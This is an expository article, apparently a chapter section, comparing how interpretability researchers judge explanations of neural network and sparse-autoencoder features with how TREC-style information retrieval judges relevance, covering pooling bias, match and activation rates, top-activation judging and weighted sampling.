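# Using Relevance Judgments to Check Explanations of Neural Network Features

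## What it means to judge a feature explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks' internal parts to learn how they compute their outputs. Much of the work is labelling, in which researchers pick a component, look at the inputs that activate it, and write a short description such as "legal text". They usually check the description by deciding whether it applies to individual inputs. Information retrieval (IR), the branch of computer science behind search engines, has relied on a very similar judgment since the 1960s, in which people read documents and decide whether each is relevant to a search request. The comparison is useful, but the two kinds of judgment differ in a few important ways.

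### Features, activations and explanations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token at every layer as a long list of numbers. A neuron is one position in that list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. Researchers can record the activation on every input in a large set, called the probing dataset. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) extends the idea to any part of a network that yields one number per input, which it calls a unit but which is more commonly called a feature. A feature is active on an input when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, often zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "feature" more strictly, for structures that also causally affect what the model does, and a record of activations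 cannot establish that effect by itself.

Single neurons are hard to describe because they can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

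A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of neuron activations, x, into a much longer list of feature activations f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. Its decoder then rebuilds the original list as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction for one feature, and b is a constant. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations, which drives most of them to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Its largest SAE had about 34 million features, and an average of fewer than 300 were active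 on each token.

Feature A/1/3450, from the smaller model studied by Bricken and colleagues, is a favourable case. Its explanation, the short text describing the inputs that activate it, is "Arabic script". To check this, the team needed a label for every token. Arabic script has its own blocks of Unicode characters, so they could calculate how much more likely each token was in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole, and use that score as the label. Arabic made up 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The latter share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5. The feature also missed some Arabic. In a handful of random examples, it was inactive on the prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

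Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose such features because they are easy to analyse. Their example of a harder case is text about fantasy games, which no simple formula can pick out. For most explanations, someone has to look at the input and decide whether the explanation applies. That decision is a judgment, and the person who makes it is a rater. A judgment can be a yes or no, or a grade on a longer scale.

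### The test collection

IR researchers compare search systems using a test collection. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) defines this as a set of documents, a set of search needs, and a mapping from each need to the documents that answer it. Soboroff works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has run the best-known series of such evaluations, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), since 1991. At TREC, each search need is written as a topic, which describes what a user wants to know more fully than a typical search query does. The person who created the topic reads documents and decides which are relevant. Each competing system ranks the documents for each topic. A formula compares each ranking with the relevance judgments, and the average over all topics is the system's score.

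*Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) describes one such collection, TREC-COVID. It grew over five rounds in 2020, and in the last round it covered 191,175 scientific articles and 50 topics. Ninety-two teams submitted 556 sets of results. Topic 12 consists of the query "coronavirus quarantine", a question about best practices for quarantine in hospitals and at home, and a narrative specifying that the user wants information on quarantine activities and duration for people exposed or infected. Judging every article for every topic would have taken about 9.6 million decisions. The assessors made 69,318, mostly on articles that the competing systems had ranked highly, a shortcut that information retrieval researchers call pooling.

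### Features as search systems

The parts of a test collection line up with the parts of a feature evaluation as follows.

| Search evaluation | Feature evaluation |
|---|---|
| Document | Input, such as a passage of text |
| Topic | Explanation |
| Relevance judgment | Judgment of whether the explanation applies to the input |
| Search system | Feature |
| Position in the ranking | Activation |
| Retrieved documents | Inputs on which the feature is active |

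By analogy with search, a feature "retrieves" an input by activating on it. Sorting the probing dataset by activation gives a ranked list, and the activation threshold determines where the list ends. Interpretability researchers have mostly framed the task as prediction or classification instead, and conclusions drawn from the search analogy are inferences until someone tests them on features.

The largest difference is that an explanation can be false, while a search topic can't, because it only records what a person wants to know. If a system returns articles about vaccines for the quarantine topic, the system has failed. But an explanation is a hypothesis about what a feature does, so when the feature activates on inputs that don't fit it, the explanation is the first thing to doubt.

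An explanation can score well on an automatic check and still be inaccurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 explanations from the group with the highest autointerpretability scores, about the top 0.6% of neurons. This score measures how well a model can predict a neuron's activations from its explanation. Huang and colleagues read each explanation literally, as a claim that the neuron activates on all the strings that fit it and on no others. On average, the neurons activated on 64% of the test strings that fit their explanations, and only half of the strings that activated them fit. The test sentences were constructed for the audit, so these percentages should not be read as rates for ordinary text, but they are poor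 results for explanations that scored so highly.

Such errors are unsurprising because an explanation is typically a phrase that a language model writes to cover a few of the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examines the published explanations of features whose activations distinguish high-scoring summaries from low-scoring ones. The explanations came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, and one small model had written all of them. Of 140 distinct features, 36 had explanations about numbers or quantities, 21 about code or markup, and only a few about anything related to the quality of writing. The features may respond to something in the summaries that the explanations missed, or their link with quality may be incidental, but the explanations alone don't show which. The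 forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* raises a similar worry about the best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Templeton and colleagues named after the Golden Gate Bridge. According to the post, most of the time when this feature activates, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

When an explanation and an SAE feature disagree, either may be at fault, because the feature comes from a separate round of training that may have gone wrong. With a neuron, which is part of the network itself, the fault lies with the explanation. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that it is hard to tell an inaccurate description from a feature that fails to activate where it should with a test based on an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe one such failure, in which a feature for words that start with "s" may stay inactive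 on "short" because a narrower feature for that word activates instead. They also report that two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features. Search evaluation has no equivalent to this uncertainty about both the request and the system.

Explanations are also much terser than topics. They resemble the query line of a TREC-COVID topic, without the question and narrative that an assessor uses to decide borderline cases. Huang and colleagues found that explanations "often need their own explanations". For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves open whether 2000 and 2003 count. The same problem occurs in a real label for a feature in the small model GPT-2. Neuronpedia lists two machine-written explanations for it, "text related to legal matters and legality" and "terms related to legal status and legality". A paragraph from a lease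 that never uses the word "legal" or a related word fits the first explanation but arguably not the second. The feature is active on only about one in nine thousand tokens (0.011%), and the word whose probability it raises most is "legally", well ahead of "lawfully". This hints that the feature is narrower than either explanation, but raters who saw only the label couldn't know this.

Scoring also differs. TREC-COVID used the same set of topics for every system and averaged each system's scores across them. A feature usually has one explanation, or a few rival ones, and the goal is to judge a single pairing of feature and explanation, so errors that would cancel out over 50 topics remain in the result.

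### Two rates and a correlation

If a rater has judged every input in the probing dataset, two fractions describe how well the explanation and the feature fit each other. The numerator of both is the number of inputs that activate the feature and match the explanation.

- The match rate among active inputs divides that number by the number of active inputs.
- The activation rate among matching inputs divides it by the number of matching inputs.

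A toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows why one fraction is not enough to judge an explanation. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron for pets activates on the first three. The explanation "pet" has a match rate and an activation rate of 1. "Animal" also has a match rate of 1, since all three active pictures show animals, but the neuron activates on only half of the animals. "Dog" has an activation rate of 1, since the neuron activates on both dogs, but only two of the three active pictures match. Testing only the match rate can therefore miss that an explanation is too broad, and testing only the activation rate can miss that it is too narrow.

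The two rates also differ in real features. Tian and colleagues gave a language model texts that activate a feature of an SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B model, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with autointerpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. These apparently well-explained features had already passed a filter that removed rare features and may have favoured simple ones. The test was also lenient, because the new texts imitated the feature's own examples and did not have to cover everything a written explanation would include. When the researchers added machine-written explanations to the instructions in early trials, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature, which they attributed to the explanations being too general.

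The Pearson correlation combines both kinds of error in a single number. Write aᵢ for the activation on input i and cᵢ for its label, with 1 for a match and 0 for no match. Over n inputs the correlation is

r = (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ − mean of a)(cᵢ − mean of c) / (σₐ · σ_c)

where σ is the standard deviation. It equals 1 when activations rise and fall in perfect step with the labels and is near 0 when the two have no linear relation. Because it uses the activations themselves, a strong activation on a non-matching input costs more than a faint one. Bricken and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between their Arabic feature and the Arabic label over 40 million tokens. How correlation compares with other scoring formulas is a subject in its own right.

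The names of the two rates are easy to confuse. Someone from IR would call the match rate precision, the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and the activation rate recall, the share of relevant items that the system retrieves. Oikarinen and colleagues swap these names because they treat the activation as the truth and the explanation as a prediction of it. An active input that the explanation fails to cover is then a missed case, so the share of active inputs it covers is recall. Their appendix works through the alternative, in which the judgments are the truth and the feature is the classifier. This swaps false positives with false negatives, and therefore precision with recall. They call the choice between the two framings arbitrary. Soboroff observes the same symmetry in search, where one can declare the system's output to be the truth and measure the assessor against it.

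| Usage | Match rate among active inputs | Activation rate among matching inputs |
|---|---|---|
| IR reading | precision | recall |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Huang and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Bricken and colleagues | specificity | sensitivity |

The term "specificity" is also risky because in medical statistics it means the share of non-matching cases that correctly test negative. For a rare feature, that share is close to 1 almost regardless of how good the explanation is.

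### An example with legal text

Suppose a probing dataset holds 100,000 passages, and a feature has the explanation "legal text". A passage counts as active if any token in it activates the feature. In this dataset, 1,000 passages are active, 5,000 are legal text, and 900 are both.

| | Legal text | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 4,100 | 94,900 | 99,000 |
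| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The match rate among active inputs is 900/1,000, or 0.90, and the activation rate among matching inputs is 900/5,000, or 0.18. Each should be compared with the rate expected from a feature with no connection to law. Such a feature would have a match rate of about 0.05, which is the prevalence of legal text (its share of the whole dataset), and an activation rate of about 0.01, which is the share of all passages on which the feature is active. The feature is therefore strongly related to legal text, but it is inactive on 82% of legal passages.

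For yes/no labels on both sides the correlation reduces to the share of passages that are both active and legal, minus the share expected by chance, divided by the two standard deviations:

r = (0.009 − 0.01 × 0.05) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

When active and matching inputs are both rare, as here, the correlation is close to the geometric mean of the two rates, √(0.90 × 0.18) ≈ 0.40. A moderate correlation can therefore come from one high rate and one low rate, or from two moderate rates, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

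The rates also don't show whether a low activation rate is due to the explanation or to the feature. Suppose the 900 legal passages that activate the feature all concern contracts, and the dataset contains 1,100 passages of legal text about contracts. Under the explanation "legal text about contracts", the match rate stays at 0.90, while the activation rate rises to 0.82 and the correlation to about 0.86. In that case, the original explanation was too broad. But the 900 might instead be a haphazard selection of legal passages, with other features active on the rest. Rewording the explanation would then not help much, because the low activation rate would be due to the feature itself.

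### Four ways to collect the judgments

The 0.18 takes far more reading to measure than the 0.90. A rater can establish the 0.90 by reading the 1,000 active passages, or a sample of them. The 0.18 also depends on the 4,100 legal passages scattered among the 99,000 on which the feature is inactive. A random sample of 1,000 passages would contain about 50 legal ones, and the feature would be active on about nine of those.

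Researchers have dealt with the effort of judging in different ways. Many judge only the inputs with the strongest activations, which Oikarinen and colleagues describe as perhaps the most common practice, and measure only the match rate. Others sample from all inputs, drawing more heavily on those likely to be informative, and correct for the imbalance afterwards. Raters can also judge examples without an explanation, by looking at several inputs that activate a feature and deciding whether a further input belongs with them. Tian and colleagues used this design to check their generated texts. A fourth approach is to replace the raters with a language or vision model. Soboroff advises against this for search evaluation, arguing that no system can then score higher than the model that made the judgments.

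## Judging only the inputs that activate a feature most

The quickest way to check a feature label such as "legal text" is to sort the probing dataset by the feature's activation, show raters the top passages, and count how many fit the label. If raters accept 18 of the top 20, the score is 0.90. This score is the match rate among active inputs, with an unusually high threshold for counting an input as active.

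The practice comes from computer vision. The early examples that Oikarinen and colleagues cite include *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) and *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023), which labelled neurons in image classifiers. Both projects chose labels automatically and had crowdsourced raters check them. The raters saw images that strongly activated a neuron and decided whether the label described them. Oikarinen and colleagues formalize this by counting an image as a match if at least half of its raters accept the label. The score is the share of top images that match. Raters don't see lower-ranked images, because judgments on them couldn't change the score. Bau and colleagues also had a measure that used the other images. They compiled a dataset with concept labels and computed how much the regions that activated a neuron overlapped with the regions that showed the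 concept.

Researchers still use this design for language models, often with a model in place of the crowd. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for writing explanations of SAE features, includes a filter based on a language model. The model is given an explanation and snippets that activate the feature, and it marks whether each snippet matches the explanation. It then grades from 1 to 5 how consistently the most active words express one property. The model is given no snippets on which the feature is inactive, but its prompt includes a warning about vague explanations such as "things" or "important words", which is one way to catch an overly broad label without counterexamples.

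### The case for top activations

The obvious reason to judge only the top-activating inputs is cost. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million features, so twenty judgments per feature would require 680 million judgments. Machine judges make this more practical, but they still cost money. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, estimated in 2024 that automatically interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

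The argument for judging only the inputs that activate a feature most is stronger for rare features. The GPT-2 feature that Neuronpedia labels as legal text is active on about 0.011% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would most likely contain no active tokens. Finding twenty by random sampling would take about 180,000 tokens, while sorting by activation finds twenty immediately.

Strong activations are also the clearest evidence of what a feature responds to. For the Arabic feature studied by Bricken and colleagues, the match rate was far higher among strong activations than among weak ones. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features on each token and set the rest to zero. They paraphrased texts and checked which features stayed active. After paraphrasing, 94.1% of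 activations disappeared among features that had barely made the cutoff on the original text, compared with 0.6% among those furthest above it. If weak activations depend that much on wording, a rater who wants to know what a feature is about has good reason to start with the strongest ones.

Twenty matches out of twenty is also strong evidence that the feature and the label are related. If legal text makes up 5% of a dataset and the feature has nothing to do with law, the chance that its top twenty passages are all legal is 0.05²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶. Even for a label that fits half of all passages, the chance is about one in a million. If the label doesn't fit the strongest inputs, twenty judgments are enough to show that it is wrong or seriously incomplete.

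Judging only the inputs that activate a feature most doesn't show how many inputs that match the explanation leave the feature inactive. Information retrieval researchers have a similar problem because they mainly judge the documents their systems rank highly, and they have spent decades measuring how many relevant documents they miss.

### How TREC builds a pool

The TREC-8 collection, built in 1999, is a good example because researchers have tested it so thoroughly. It has about 525,000 documents, mostly news, and 50 topics. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, describe the procedure:

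1. Each team runs its search system on every topic and submits the ranked lists. One set of lists is a run. TREC-8 received 129 runs from 41 teams.
2. For each topic, the organisers take the top 100 documents from selected runs (71 of them at TREC-8) and merge them into one pool without duplicates.
3. An assessor reads every document in the pool and marks it relevant or not relevant.
4. Every document outside the pool counts as not relevant.

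The 71 lists of 100 documents had 7,100 entries, but they overlapped so much that the average pool held about 1,700 documents. The assessors made 86,830 judgments in total, covering roughly 0.3% of the documents for each topic.

The fourth step is clearly wrong for some documents. The hope is that good systems of different kinds will together find most of the relevant documents, so that the error is small and affects all systems about equally. Thirteen of the TREC-8 runs turned out to matter a great deal. These were manual runs, in which a person intervened in the search, sometimes by rewriting queries or reading results along the way.

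### Tests of pooling bias

A pool can be unfair to a system that did not help to build it, because the system may retrieve relevant documents that nobody has judged, and each of them will count as a mistake. Zobel (1998) simulated this by taking an existing run, deleting from the judgments every relevant document that only this run had contributed, and scoring the run again. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports that, when this is repeated for each run, scores change by an average of 0.5% for the TREC-5 collection and 2.2% for TREC-3. Replacing the assessors can change scores by as much, so researchers considered the collections safe to reuse.

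But Zobel also found that pools missed many relevant documents, especially on topics that had a lot of them, so the systems' recall looked better than it was. Pooling only the top 10 documents from each run made the early collections substantially worse, while pooling the top 50 did not.

A depth of 50 turned out not to be enough for larger collections. In 2005, TREC reused 50 old topics on AQUAINT, a set of just over a million news articles and about twice the size of the previous collection. Fifty runs contributed their top 55 articles for each topic. One of these, from Buckley at Sabir Research, built its queries in an unusual way. It took the 250 terms that occurred most often in articles already judged relevant in the older collection, while most systems relied heavily on the words of the topic. The run performed only slightly above the median, yet it contributed 405 relevant articles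 that none of the other 49 had found. Without them, its score would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266. (The score is mean average precision, which rewards a system for ranking relevant documents near the top.)

Buckley and colleagues traced the anomaly to the words in topic titles. A typical title word appeared in 72% of the articles judged relevant in AQUAINT, but in 59% of those judged relevant in the older collection, for the same topics. The figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics. Search systems rank documents containing the title words first. A larger collection has more of these documents, and in a large enough collection they fill all 55 places. Relevant articles that use other words are then ranked too low for an assessor to read.

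The effect was probably worse in the web collections of 25 million pages that TREC built in 2004 and 2005. In both, an average title word appeared in almost nine out of ten pages judged relevant. Yet Zobel's test gave a fairly reassuring result for the 2005 collection.

| Collection | Documents | Share of pool judged relevant | Average change in Zobel's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 | 528,155 | 5.4% | 0.8% |
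| AQUAINT | 1,033,461 | 17.4% | 3.2% |
| Web pages, 2004 | 25,000,000 | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| Web pages, 2005 | 25,000,000 | 23.0% | 3.9% |

The likely reason is that nearly all of the web runs relied on title words. Deleting one run's unique finds reveals little if all the runs miss the same pages. Buckley and colleagues therefore treat the third column as a further warning sign. When almost a quarter of a pool is relevant, the systems were probably still finding relevant pages at the depth where judging stopped. They considered several repairs, including having assessors next judge a document from whichever system has just produced a relevant one. By their estimate, this would let TREC search about twice as deep for the same effort, which is still too shallow for collections of this size. Random sampling is another option. When Soboroff (2007) tried it on the web pages, the sample ranked the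 systems somewhat differently than the pool had.

Voorhees and colleagues later tested an old pool on technology that did not exist when TREC built the pool. They ran three neural search models and two conventional baselines on TREC-8, merged the top 50 documents from these with results from 52 older runs that had never contributed to the pool, and removed every document that already had a judgment, which left 3,842. Assessors found only 158 relevant, and none for 18 of the 50 topics. The researchers then ranked all 134 runs with the old judgments and again with the expanded set. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.993 for average precision and 0.999 for the precision of the top ten results.

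This is strong evidence that a deep and varied pool can give a fair ranking of systems, but it doesn't show that the pool was complete. In a second experiment, the same researchers removed the 1,131 relevant documents that only manual runs had contributed, then tried to recover them with new pools that included the neural models. They recovered fewer than 100. Roughly a fifth of the known relevant documents were now missing, but τ stayed at 0.98 or above because most systems had never ranked those documents highly. That is good enough for TREC, whose purpose is to compare systems, but the smaller set would give the wrong figure for the share of relevant documents a system finds.

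### Scores that skip unjudged documents

Instead of counting unjudged documents as not relevant, a score can leave them out. The best-known example is bpref, short for "binary preference", which Buckley and Voorhees introduced in 2004. It uses only pairs of judged documents and measures how often a system ranks a relevant one above a non-relevant one. If a topic has R judged relevant documents, then

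bpref = (1/R) · Σ (1 − nᵣ / R)

The sum runs over the relevant documents that the system retrieved, and nᵣ is the number of judged non-relevant documents ranked above document r, up to a maximum of R. If there are four relevant documents and one judged non-relevant document is ranked above only the last two, bpref is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.75)/4 = 0.875. Adding unjudged documents between them would not change the score.

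Bpref helps when judgments are sparse but representative, but it can't correct for a biased selection because it ignores unjudged documents. Buckley and colleagues note that bpref and mean average precision ranked the systems almost identically on the web collections, and that for a while the organisers took this as a sign that pooling still worked.

### A pool from a single system

The top activations of a feature are like a pool to which only one system has contributed. The TREC-8 pool combined 71 runs and still depended on a few manual ones to find over a thousand documents. Because a feature's pool has no second run, it never includes an input that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature.

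In the legal-text example, the feature activates on 900 legal passages and misses 4,100, but raters who judge only the top twenty may well find that all twenty are legal. Twenty passages drawn at random from the active ones, 90% of which are legal, would all be legal about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The chance is probably higher for the top twenty, because strong activations tend to match more often than weak ones. The true activation rate among matching inputs is 0.18, but the raters would have seen the same twenty passages if no inactive passage were legal, which would make the rate 1, or if all 99,000 were, which would make it 0.009.

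The usual IR conventions don't help. If unjudged passages count as non-matching, even a rater who reads all 1,000 active passages will calculate an activation rate of 900/900, or 1. Bpref for the top twenty is also 1, because no judged non-match ranks above a match. Zobel's test would remove the matches that only this feature found, leaving no matches in the pool.

Missing judgments also raise a feature's score, which is a worse error than the one they cause in TREC. There, unjudged documents mostly lower the scores of new systems, so Buckley and colleagues could conclude that published improvements remain valid, although some good methods may not have got the credit they deserved. Interpretability researchers hope to see a pool full of matches, but Buckley and colleagues treat such a pool as a sign that judging stopped too early.

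The bias matters even if the aim is only to choose the better of two explanations, just as TREC only compares systems. If all the top passages are about contracts, then "legal text about contracts", "legal text" and "formal writing" all score twenty out of twenty, just as "pet" and "animal" tied for the pet neuron. A broader explanation never scores lower than a narrower one, because it fits every passage the narrower one fits.

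### What features miss

Experiments on real features suggest that such misses are fairly common. Tian and colleagues tested features on texts that a language model had written to resemble each feature's examples, and found that 6% of the features with high autointerpretability scores activated on half or fewer of these texts. They call the probability that a feature activates on such texts its sensitivity.

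A low result could mean that the language model wrote poor imitations. To check, the researchers mixed 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature with real activating texts and unrelated ones. Raters then compared each text with the feature's examples without knowing its source. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real activating texts, and only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. So most of the failures occurred because the features don't respond to every text that resembles their examples, not because the imitations were poor.

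Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. In a family of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found a similar decline in GPT-2 with a stricter test, which used paraphrases instead of similar texts. As they increased both the size of the SAE and k, the number of features it keeps per token, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features stayed above 0.95.

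The two papers differ on the cause. When Huang, Jiang and colleagues varied size and k separately, size made little difference, but raising k from 32 to 128 cut rare-feature sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497. In the SAEs that Tian and colleagues tested, size mattered even with the number of active features held roughly constant, and more active features were associated with slightly higher sensitivity. The difference may come from the features each team included, or from scale, as the largest SAE in the GPT-2 study had only 12,288 features. That study counts a feature as rare if it is active on between 0.5% and 5% of the recorded activations, which is at least 45 times as often as the GPT-2 feature for legal text. Neither paper has much evidence on features as rare as that one.

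The top of the ranking also depends on which texts are in the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early language model from Google, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported that the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly could suggest one simple concept in one collection of text and a different one in another. For example, the legal feature's top twenty texts might all be contracts in a dataset of business documents and all be rulings in a dataset of court records, so raters would confirm a different label for each dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend evaluating an explanation on different data from the data used to write it, which prevents simple overfitting. But if both sets come from the same collection of business documents, the raters will see contracts again.

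A feature may also track something that merely accompanies the property in its label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested features that appeared to respond to reasoning. For some, the researchers could suppress the feature by altering the reasoning texts that activated it most strongly. They concluded that sparse autoencoders can favour simple cues that often accompany reasoning. A rater who sees only the original texts would find reasoning in all of them.

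### Adding random inputs or close negatives

A popular compromise is top-and-random sampling, which takes half of the inputs from the strongest activations and half at random from the whole dataset. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues both used it to compute autointerpretability scores. For the legal feature, this could mean judging 25 top passages and 25 random ones. Suppose the top 25 are all legal, and the random 25 contain one legal passage on which the feature is inactive, about the expected number. With yes/no values for activation and label, the correlation is 0.96 over these 50 passages but 0.39 over the whole dataset.

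The sample is misleading because active passages make up half of it but only 1% of the dataset. In the dataset, the legal passages that the feature misses outnumber the ones it catches by more than four to one, but the sample contains only one missed passage. For rarer properties, the sample will usually contain none. If a label fits one passage in a thousand, 25 random passages will include no match about 97.5% of the time.

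Oikarinen and colleagues measured the damage on neurons in vision and language models. They doubled the number of matches by marking random extra inputs as matches, then checked whether each score fell as it should. Correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons when they used all the inputs, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling. On neurons whose function was already known, they also measured how well each score separated correct explanations from incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88 on all inputs and 0.66 on the top-and-random sample. Judging only the strongest activations scored 0.67, so the random half seems to have added very little. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is also why the GPT-2 XL explanations audited by Huang, Geiger and colleagues scored so high but did so badly when read literally.

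Most random inputs are too unrelated to a feature to show whether its explanation is too broad. A recipe, for example, fits neither "legal text" nor a narrower label such as "contracts". In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead look for close negatives, which are sentences similar to the activating ones that do not activate the feature. For a feature that responds only to contracts, a court ruling would be a good close negative. If a rater accepts it as legal text, the explanation has predicted an activation that doesn't occur. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that close negatives falsify explanations more effectively, and that existing explanations tend to be too broad.

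In IR terms, the similarity search is a second system contributing to the pool. It adds inputs that the feature itself would never have retrieved, much as the manual runs did at TREC-8. But a search for similar wording will miss matching passages that are worded very differently. Because the researcher deliberately picks hard cases, the share of close negatives that fit the label is not an estimate of any rate in the whole dataset. Close negatives can show that an explanation is too broad, but estimating how many matches the feature misses requires a sample drawn with known probabilities.

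### The reply for sparse features

Defenders of top-activation judging can accept most of this for neurons and still think SAE features are different. Training pushes each SAE feature to be active rarely and, ideally, for a single reason. If a feature has only one meaning, its weaker activations show the same thing as its strongest ones, so raters who see only the strongest don't miss a second meaning. Inputs that match the label but leave the feature inactive may not count against the label either, because a narrower feature may activate on them instead, as with the feature for words starting with "s" that stays inactive on "short". On this view, an explanation describes what is in the text when the feature is active, but doesn't imply that the feature is active whenever that thing is in the text.

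The sensitivity results partly support judging only the top examples. Average sensitivity was at least 0.85 even in the million-feature SAEs, so the top examples were a reasonable guide to similar text for a typical feature that passed the study's filters.

But those filters removed 51% to 79% of features in the same family of SAEs, with the largest losses in the widest ones. Tian and colleagues dropped features that activated too rarely to supply 15 examples and features that often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the surrounding text. The case for judging only top activations is strongest for rare features, because a random sample finds so few of their activations, but we also know least about what these features miss.

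The defence also assumes that the feature has one meaning, which can't be established from the top of the ranking alone. The Arabic feature is a good candidate for a single meaning, but Bricken and colleagues could say so only because they had a label for every token and could also look at the weak activations. Drawing the twenty inputs from the whole range of activations instead of the top would give a representative match rate among active inputs for the same effort, although it would still miss matching inputs that don't activate the feature.

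Some uses of a feature require knowing how often it stays inactive on inputs that fit its explanation, and others don't. Someone who wants to know why a feature is active on a particular passage needs only the match rate, the share of active inputs that fit the explanation, which can be estimated from a modest number of judgments. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If it activates on all of them, studying it can reveal how the model handles harmful requests in general; otherwise, the findings apply only to the requests that activate it. Anyone using the feature as an alarm would also need to know how many harmful requests fail to activate it, which can't be learned from its top activations because they exclude those requests.

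## Judging a weighted sample of all inputs

Raters who read only a feature's top activations learn nothing about the 4,100 legal passages that the example feature misses. But they don't have to read all 99,000 inactive passages to find out about them. A researcher can draw passages at random, record each one's chance of being selected, and weight each judgment by the inverse of that chance. A passage with a 1 in 500 chance counts as 500 passages, and one that was certain to be selected counts as one. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

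The weighting works because each matching passage adds 1, on average, to the estimated number of matches. If a matching passage has probability π of being selected, it adds 1/π when selected and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is π × 1/π = 1 for any π above zero. The researcher can therefore send raters mostly to the passages that are likely to be informative without biasing the estimate, as long as every passage has a known chance above zero. Judging only the top twenty passages gives all the others a chance of zero, and no weight can correct for that.

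### Sampling in search evaluation

IR researchers took up random sampling in the 2000s to reduce the reading that a pool requires. The simplest version is inferred average precision, which Yilmaz and Aslam introduce in *Inferred AP*. Average precision is the usual score for a ranked list. At the rank of each relevant document, one computes precision, the share of documents down to that rank that are relevant, and then averages these figures. Yilmaz and Aslam noticed that the same number is the expected result of a random experiment:

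1. Pick a relevant document at random and note its rank, k.
2. Pick a rank at random from 1 to k.
3. Record 1 if the document at that rank is relevant, and 0 if not.

When assessors have read only a random part of the pool, each step can be estimated from what they have read. The expected precision at rank k is

1/k + (m/k) · (share of judged documents above rank k that are relevant)

where m is the number of documents above rank k that belong to the pool. Suppose a relevant document is at rank 10, six of the nine documents above it are in the pool, and assessors have read four of those six and found one relevant. The estimate is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25.

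Yilmaz and Aslam tested this on TREC-8 by discarding most of the judgments. With a random 5% of them, inferred average precision differed from average precision computed from all the judgments by 0.046 (root mean square), while bpref differed by 0.197. This comparison puts bpref at a disadvantage because it was never meant to reproduce the value of average precision. The two measures were closer in how well they preserved the order of the systems, with a Kendall's τ of 0.84 for inferred average precision and 0.81 for bpref.

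The formula still counts every document outside the pool as not relevant, so it corrects for unread documents in the pool but not for relevant documents outside it. Sampling only from a feature's active inputs has the same limitation.

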